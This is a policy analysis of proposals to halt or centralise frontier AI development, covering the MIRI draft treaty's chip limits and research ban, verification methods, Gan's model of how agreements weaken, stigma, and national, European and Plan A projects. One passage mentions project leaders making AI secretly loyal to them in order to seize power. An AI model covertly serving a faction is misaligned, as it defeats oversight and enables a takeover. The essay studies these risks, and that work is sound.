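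Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a data centre with slow cables could run models for customers but not train them. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs. Chips that can securely report their own activity might take two to five years to develop. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

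The draft would also authorise members to sabotage, seize or bomb any country's hardware if they had credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence, though sanctions and visa bans would normally come first. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

### Why the treaty needs both parts

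Limits on chips would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Under Gundlach and colleagues' lower estimate for small training runs, a 1.5-fold improvement a year, the limit would be about five chips after three years, which is more manageable, but it would keep falling.

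Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another invention like it could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning, and an approach unlike deep learning might hardly need specialised chips.

A research ban without limits on chips would let companies train ever larger models with the methods they already had. It would also be harder to check, because AI research leaves few physical traces apart from its chips.

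The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many small clusters, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Drug discovery, climate models and other specialised work could continue. A technical body would decide which restricted topics scientists could study under supervision and which would be banned outright. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned work. As with a research cap, it would be hard to draw the boundary between restricted and permitted research.

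### Twenty-eight ways to check a research ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways for governments to gain confidence that others are obeying such a ban. Five of them prevent violations or encourage compliance instead of detecting violations.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for informants, spying, searches, undercover recruiters | Inspectors may not know where to look |
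| Known high-risk organisations | 12 | AI that screens code, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, review before publication | Staff may keep some work out of sight |
| Registered chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, screening what people ask models to do | Hidden chips escape it |
| The spread of models and know-how | 3 | Guarding models that can do AI research, keeping methods secret | Secrets are small and easy to steal |

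The list is meant to deal with three kinds of violator. A secret national project would be good at hiding and might have its own data centre. A known organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would have great expertise but generally obey the law. Rogue academics would have few resources and probably progress slowly, unless they found a completely new approach.

Scher expects informants and intelligence services to be the most effective against covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI would give employees a financial reason to speak up. The people who knew about He Jiankui's experiment had no such incentive.

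Small experiments are an obvious gap in any such system. About half the inventions that Barnett traced took no more than eight H100s to develop, and the draft would let anyone run twice that many unmonitored. Scher accepts that no known method could reliably find clusters of that size, but says that many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Researchers would need far more chips to test whether an idea works at scale, and still more to benefit from it if it does. If they used a registered data centre, inspectors looking for unfamiliar methods might catch them.

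This works well against rogue academics but not against a government with a hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Many small clusters could also replace a large one if researchers learned to train across them efficiently. Ten groups of 16 chips could then reach the banned level in about ten weeks, instead of the two years one group would need, so the draft would restrict research on this kind of training.

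Automated AI research makes the ban even harder to verify. Today a covert project needs human experts, who may reveal it. Once AI can do the research, the project will need only chips and a good enough model. But inspectors could monitor AI systems doing research much more closely than human researchers without invading anyone's privacy.

### How much research would continue

Scher guesses that if the research became a crime, total effort on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. The paper calls this figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. The guess rests on the threat of prison, the stigma that Scher expects to follow and the likely loss of investment, but there is no data on how much each would contribute.

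Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so the range of 1% to 10% would be the work of 50 to 500 people. DeepSeek's paper on V3 had 199 authors. If a single government gathered the remaining researchers, it could staff a project of that size with 500 people but not with 50.

By Whitfill and colleagues' formula, progress would be about 21 months behind if both the researchers and the compute in frontier work fell to 10% of their previous levels, and nearly three and a half years behind if both fell to 1%. These estimates are rough, because the formula is unreliable for losses this large. It also assumes that both would then grow again at their old rates. A treaty that kept them from growing would lengthen the delay for as long as it held.

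*Why a research ban?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a more optimistic guess that a law against publishing clever new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. The police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, much as they would with someone enriching uranium in a garage. This guess and Scher's could both be right, because a few determined researchers could do much more than their share of the work.

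### Law as a source of stigma

Geoffrey Miller expected laws against AI to follow moral disgust, as China's criminal ban on gene-edited babies followed the outcry over He Jiankui. Scher instead expects research to become disreputable because it is illegal.

A legal ban could well make the research disreputable. Campaigners against AI have struggled to say which of the many people who work on it deserve blame, but with a ban the public would know which work is forbidden. Universities, banks and investors would stop supporting that work to obey the law, whatever they thought of it. Young researchers would no longer see it in journals or at conferences, and would come to regard it as something respectable people don't do. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with publication and funding because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

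Law could also reduce the problem of the most careful people leaving first, because the threat of prison deters even people who do not care what their friends think. Those who continued the research would still tend to be the boldest, or to have a government's protection.

But a law does not always create a stigma. Scher and colleagues cite the United States' treatment of encryption as a munition until 1996 as a precedent for controlling research, yet cryptographers did not become outcasts. People probably have to accept the reason for a law before they look down on those who break it. Soviet weapons scientists could tell themselves that the Americans were breaking the same treaty, so inspections may be needed to create a stigma as well as to enforce a treaty.

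It would also be hard to tell how much of the stigma came from the law. Scher and colleagues think governments would probably sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were already widespread, and widespread fear would make the research disreputable anyway.

### Why agreements weaken as compute grows

A halt may become harder to keep even if both countries still want it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. One country starts six months ahead. If only that country stopped, the other would need 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

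If both countries stop but the follower later cheats, it will have more chips the longer it has waited. It catches up with the leader in 8.6 months if it starts cheating after one year of the pause, and in 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

Gan scores the outcomes for each country: 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating without a response, and 1 for an open race. Suppose inspectors uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond. They then catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if

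*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

Monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m* on the same scale. A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. The rate can be both high enough to be effective and low enough for countries to accept only if *w* is at least 6.9 months. With Gan's numbers, *w* meets this condition until month 18.9.

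| Change to the example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Responding to a discovery takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least month 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
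| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

The dates are illustrative because Gan chose the scores and costs without evidence. The direction of the effects is more believable, and it suggests that cheap, fast inspection would be very valuable.

In Gan's model, growth in compute weakens the agreement by shortening the 12 months the leader has to respond. If compute stopped growing, the leader would keep all 12 months. The draft treaty would let the United States and China limit annual production of AI chips, partly so that no country could build up the means to race ahead suddenly. Secret improvements in algorithms could also shorten the response time, which is another reason to control research as well as compute.

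Deterrence in this model is also weaker than Scher and colleagues would want. At the start, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Lowering that to 10% would take 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence anywhere as a threat to everyone, so the deterrence they want would require governments to value the treaty far more than they do in this example.

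A higher risk of catastrophe makes the treaty more valuable, but too high a risk could undermine it. If a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to race would not be believable. Under those conditions, Gan finds that safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and that the agreement can then last only until month 10.4. If the chance were 28%, neither country would gain enough from cooperating to pay for monitoring for long.

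### Whether governments can afford to wait

In August, Barnett (2026) argued in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the chance to build the means for a halt if they wait until they need one. The paper identifies 15 developments that would make a halt harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms, new approaches to AI, the creation of a dangerous model, its release, the release of AI that can survive on its own |
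| Difficult | Untracked chips, untracked chip production, training across small clusters, failed research restrictions, dependence on AI, geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors, company influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

A finished model is much harder to control than a training run, because training may take 10,000 chips or more but a small cluster can run the result. The weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, so a thief can copy them easily, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Better algorithms are just as hard to get rid of once they are known. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the top of that range, the draft's limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within a year to stay as strict.

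Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. By that standard, governments may already be late. The draft lets people keep running existing models partly because, in August 2025, it was not clear that AI could speed up AI research much. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development. A treaty signed today would probably have to require checks on how people use their models, which is much harder than checking whether they are training one.

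Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent chips instead of owning them, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. One problem is that a lack of warning signs could then justify almost any restriction at any time. The reply is that these measures cost fairly little and do not commit anyone to a halt.

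### Chips compared with uranium

Supporters of chip controls often point out that governments have tracked uranium for decades, but a critic who advised the American government on chip export controls considers this a bad analogy. Uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure that it goes to a power station without monitoring the people who use the power. AI chips have many uses and many kinds of customers, so checking their use means looking at what those customers do. The critic spent months looking for a technical method to identify only the dangerous uses and concluded that there was probably none.

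Scher and colleagues make the same comparison with nuclear inspections, but they mainly want to know whether a chip is training a model or running one. Power use and network speed can help show which, without anyone reading a customer's messages. That is enough only while it is safe to let people run the models they have. If those models can do AI research, inspectors need to know what people ask them, so Scher's list includes software that screens prompts and replies. Automatic screening could leave almost none of these messages for people to read, but the critic's objection is stronger now than when the draft appeared.

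### The threat to liberty

The same critic fears that whoever controlled the world's chips could make an authoritarian government permanent, especially while many democracies are weakening. The research ban adds to this worry because checking compliance could involve lie detectors, searches and records of where scientists work. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of these methods to suppress opponents or legitimate research.

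Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is far more likely to end in tyranny. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. The draft treaty would share authority between rival countries. Scher and colleagues also suggest keeping inspectors' powers narrow and their work transparent.

However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier report by two of the draft's authors, rates the risk of permanently bad rule as medium both for a halt and for light regulation like today's. It rates that risk as high only for an American national project to dominate AI. The authors do not expect light regulation to last, which partly explains the difference. Their reply is therefore convincing if the alternative to a treaty is a race between governments, but less so if the alternative is many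 competing companies.

### Whether the great powers would accept

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They think leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. But leaders who accept that figure might still refuse to let a rival inspect military data centres. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but this would also make those sites the best places to cheat. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is another difficulty because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

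Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. This shows that rivals can accept such inspections if they want an agreement enough. But START limited weapons that both countries already had, and each could keep enough of them to deter the other. The MIRI draft would require rivals to give up a technology that each hopes will put it ahead.

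The draft also contains a concession to the great powers that could defeat its purpose. Any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously. At first only the United States and China would sit on that council, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no such veto, though none has yet demanded a surprise inspection. Because of the veto, the United States and China would each depend heavily on their own spies to catch the other breaking the treaty. The threat to bomb a data centre is also much less believable against a country with nuclear weapons, so the treaty would be hardest to enforce against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

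## What each lever would do to a large joint AI project

The treaty draft would stop everyone from building superintelligence. Other plans would put the most advanced work into one large project or under one joint set of rules. Some of their sponsors want to win the AI race, and others want to end it. The plans follow three models: the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb; CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together; and Plan A, a proposed deal under which the United States and China would supervise the companies that build AI.

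### A national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the most extreme version, in which the government puts all AGI work into one project under its direct control. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and the United States has not announced such a project.

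The closest official programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Huxiu's *美国启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that officials compare it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, and the federal government has committed more than $5 billion. The money goes to many teams that use AI, rather than to a staff gathered to build one thing, as in the Manhattan Project. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies only 19, and the subjects range from nuclear energy to new materials. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

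A true Manhattan Project for AI would also cost far more than the original. The largest technology companies expected to spend roughly twenty times the original's inflation-adjusted cost on data centres and AI in 2026 alone. A government would find it much easier to take over existing companies than to build a competitor.

### An international laboratory

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the European Commission in launching the newest attempt at a "CERN for AI", the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit laboratory that will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chip designer AMD, have promised €800 million of seed money over five years, and the member countries plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year. Telecompaper's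 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

A hundred million chip-hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running around the clock. If they were H100s, the laboratory would have about 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The laboratory's sponsors want it to look beyond large language models and do research that is too slow for investors and too expensive for universities.

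*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, is more ambitious. It argues that mid-sized powers could build frontier models together, though it estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Both plans aim to make their members less dependent on the United States and China, not to slow AI, and each would add another developer.

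### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. The deal leaves training to existing companies rather than a single joint laboratory. The companies publish all their AI research, so dozens catch up with the leaders. The two governments jointly raise a ceiling on capabilities, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

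Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the supervision in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Much as under the MIRI draft, the governments would control new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. The AI Futures Project expects the governments to find 98.5% of the chips.

Each country could also destroy the other's new computing power if the deal broke down, which should prevent the accumulated chips from causing a sudden jump in AI progress. Forethought gives the example of American data centres in Mongolia whose chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages.

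Plan A has no government sponsor. The AI Futures Project released it in July 2026 as a recommendation and does not expect it to happen. A month later, Lifland and colleagues suggested that the United States might do better to start with domestic limits and then extend them abroad.

### What each lever would do to the project's needs

All these projects need the same basic things, and either lever could make each of them harder to get.

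| Need | Effect of a compute limit | Effect of a loss of reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The project must stay under the limit or win an exemption | Chip designers and cloud companies may refuse to supply it |
| Electricity | Inspectors can find the site by its power use | Residents and local officials may block the site |
| Money | Extra money buys fewer chips | Legislators cut the budget, and private backers leave |
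| Skilled staff | Researchers run fewer experiments and fewer AI assistants | Recruits go elsewhere, and some staff resign |
| Partners | Members must share a fixed number of chips | Universities, companies and governments withdraw |
| Legal permission | The law may reserve large training runs for licensed projects | Voters press parliaments to withhold approval |

A government that runs a national AI project also sets its own country's compute limits, so it can exempt the project. A foreign rival could still restrict the project's hardware. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on key components from China, which leaves their supply open to spying and disruption. The government also has more control over permits than a company does. A July 2025 order speeds up federal permits for data centres, according to the government website *America's Super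 Intelligence Initiatives*.

The European laboratory would have less protection from either lever. Under the MIRI draft, its 11,400 chips could train a model for only about a day before reaching the banned level. A cap on research's share of compute would also hurt it, because it has no customers to use the rest of its chips. Governments could exempt non-profit laboratories, but companies might then do their research through them. Electricity would be less of a problem for the laboratory, since it plans to use public computers and may not need to build a data centre near anyone's home.

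Plan A depends on a compute limit, so a limit would not weaken it in the same way. Public hostility might help bring about the deal by frightening politicians into negotiating. But the plan later requires both governments to raise the limit, and people who had come to see the work as evil might not let them. The authors think that going too slowly is dangerous, because agreements between rivals tend to collapse within a few decades. Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years.

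### Whether stigma mainly hurts large, open projects

Geoffrey Miller's argument implies that stigma should hurt large, open projects most, because so many people can refuse to take part. The European laboratory needs the support of seven governments. If each independently had a 10% chance of pulling out under public pressure, the chance of losing at least one would be 52%. The laboratory could survive without Luxembourg more easily than without France or Germany. A project that relied on a single government would have only a 10% chance of losing its sponsor, but would then have no government support left.

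Staff are a bigger weakness. If the laboratory spent €1 billion over five years and used half of it to employ 500 people, it could pay them an average of €200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay some researchers millions. The laboratory would have to attract researchers mainly with open science and a good cause, and a strong stigma would remove much of that appeal. A rich company could offset the stigma with higher salaries, and a secret project could hide its staff's names.

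However, being open and non-profit could protect the laboratory's reputation. People who despise AI companies might see it as a respectable place to work, so a campaign against those companies could bring it recruits. A stigma on building frontier AI for anyone, which is what Miller wants, would hurt the laboratory. Such a stigma could weaken public, inspectable projects before it had much effect on private or secret ones.

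Small groups would also escape much of the pressure, but of the possible treaty violators Scher describes, only a secret national project is likely to have both secrecy and enough chips.

### Whether a state can supply the standing its staff lose

Governments can praise the work that campaigners condemn. On its website for "Super Intelligence", the American government says that the country is in a race and intends to win it. The site also advertises a Presidential Challenge, a national competition for pupils and teachers presented with the First Lady. Children who win White House prizes for AI may be hard to persuade later that building it is shameful.

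The Genesis Mission received about 18 applications for every project it funded, even though most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The missile defence programme also had far more applicants than it could fund during the scientists' boycott. But the Genesis applicants wanted money to use AI in science, which carries much less stigma than trying to build a superintelligence. A secret AI project might act more like the Soviet weapons programme, which replaced public credit with degrees and military rank.

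In a democracy, the state's praise means little to people who distrust the government, and a project closely linked to one president could lose its prestige when another party takes over. Patriotism might also not motivate foreign researchers, many of whom could not get the security clearance that a secret project would require. An international laboratory could employ more of them, but it would have to offer something other than national pride.

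The usual way to make a national project admirable is to say that the country must beat a rival. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that this message could make it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a large lead. A government could use the message to offset much of the stigma on its staff, but it might commit itself to a faster race by doing so.

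### How a compute limit could leave only one project

A shortage of chips gives governments a reason to merge projects. Suppose a treaty let the United States keep 10% of the computing power it now uses for frontier AI. If five companies shared this equally, each would have 2% of today's total. A single project would have the full 10%, and a government that feared China would be tempted to create one. If the government also refused licences to everyone else, the project would have no legal competitors at home.

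Without a limit, merging companies' AI projects would probably speed AI up. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. This implies that five equal companies would go about three times as fast together as one would alone. Parrack's figures imply a little over twice as fast. Forethought thinks bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas could offset some of this speedup, and that China might respond by merging its own projects. A single project would slow AI only if its managers or the government held it back.

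Compute limits do not have to produce a monopoly. Plan A, for example, would license data centres to many companies and make them publish their methods, so a newcomer could catch up without repeating years of secret research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists spreading AI among companies and countries as one of the plan's four principles.

Publishing everything would also help anyone with hidden chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. A project using the 1.5% of chips that Plan A's inspectors miss would take about four years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects hidden chips to take more than a decade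 to give a country a decisive advantage. The two timelines are not directly comparable, because under Plan A the legal projects keep improving for several years. But the gap suggests that the longer estimate depends heavily on how fast a secret project could improve its methods.

### Whether restraint would concentrate power

Carlsmith's greatest concern about slowing AI is that it could concentrate too much power in a few hands. Regulation within one country raises this concern less. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and many manufacturers compete under its rules. A government could approve AI models in much the same way while companies kept their methods secret from one another.

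That is harder between rival countries, because no neutral regulator exists. Inspectors might need to see the methods behind a new model to judge whether it was safe, and the United States would assume that anything it showed an international body would reach China. Both countries could share all their secrets, which would bring their projects close to a merger. Or one country could use military superiority, perhaps with the help of AI, to impose limits on the others. Carlsmith finds the second approach especially worrying, even if democracies lead it.

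Forethought identifies further dangers in a single Western project. No domestic competitor would have both the expertise to discover misconduct and a reason to expose it. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, since there is only one president to deal with. The project's leaders could find it easier to make the AI secretly loyal to themselves, which would help them seize power. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is.

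Careful design could reduce these risks. Many companies could adapt and sell the project's models, and the law could bar the project from investing in the media or lobbying politicians. But Forethought notes that a powerful project could abandon such rules, whereas competing companies have to offer good products to survive. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and setting dates when their powers expire. These measures would help most if they began before the project had the world's most powerful AI.

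Like Scher and colleagues, the AI Futures Project replies that the current race could itself leave a tiny group in control of superintelligence. Carlsmith adds that a slowdown would give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. Even a government that did not fear losing control of AI might support a slowdown to prevent a rival from gaining military supremacy.

Plan A was designed partly to avoid such concentration, but critics doubt that it would. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese discovery, and the two countries' presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree. The critique also warns that governments could read nearly everything people ask AI to do. The plan would eventually allow a hundred billion H100-equivalents for running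 models, but only a hundred thousand of them, or one in a million, would come with a firm promise not to store users' data.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, answered that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also rejects the charge.

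Another participant in the discussion argued that for any plan that limits AI and protects the public from its rulers, there is a similar plan without the protections, which the governments in charge would prefer. One reply, quoted in the LessWrong copy of the discussion, was that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than a single global dictator. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why those governments would keep the parts of the deal that restrained only themselves.

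Plan A could also turn into a national project. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. The reader thought an American president could take over the companies using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry.

The concern about concentrated power is therefore a strong objection to slowing AI through a single project, but a much weaker objection to a cap that leaves several companies competing. Stigma needs no licences or inspectors, so it creates no new authority that someone could abuse. But it could also concentrate power if it drove open laboratories out of business while governments and a few rich owners continued the work.

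### A few people directing many AI agents

All these projects would need fewer human staff if AI could do most of the research. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do limit total output. The table uses that limit to show the smallest number of people who, with unlimited AI labour, could match the output of 5,000 people without AI, which is roughly the number of technical staff at leading AI companies.

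The last column shows the chance that someone would expose serious wrongdoing within a year if each person independently had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. The one in 1,000 figure is only an illustration.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Fewest people needed | Chance that someone speaks out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 99% |
| 26% | 2,300 | 90% |
| 50% | 850 | 57% |
| 75% | 140 | 13% |
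| 90% | 14 | 1% |

The real numbers would be higher, because no company has unlimited AI labour and a few people might be unable to check what so many agents were doing. But a president or chief executive could find 14 loyal experts much more easily than 5,000. Public disapproval would hardly affect recruitment, and a state could give every member of such a small team money, honours and protection. Fewer people would also be in a position to refuse an order or warn outsiders, which makes Forethought's fears about a seizure of power more serious.

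If AI research were automated, large, open projects would also lose some of their advantage. A European laboratory with hundreds of excellent researchers could fall behind a team of 14 with a hundred times as many chips. The laboratory's founders hope to keep talent in Europe, but they would need to spend more of their money on computing power.

Compute limits would matter more in this situation, because inspectors could find the team's data centre even if almost nobody worked there. But if the team's project were the only one with a licence, the limit would protect it from competitors, and outsiders would have to rely on the inspectors to find out what it was doing.
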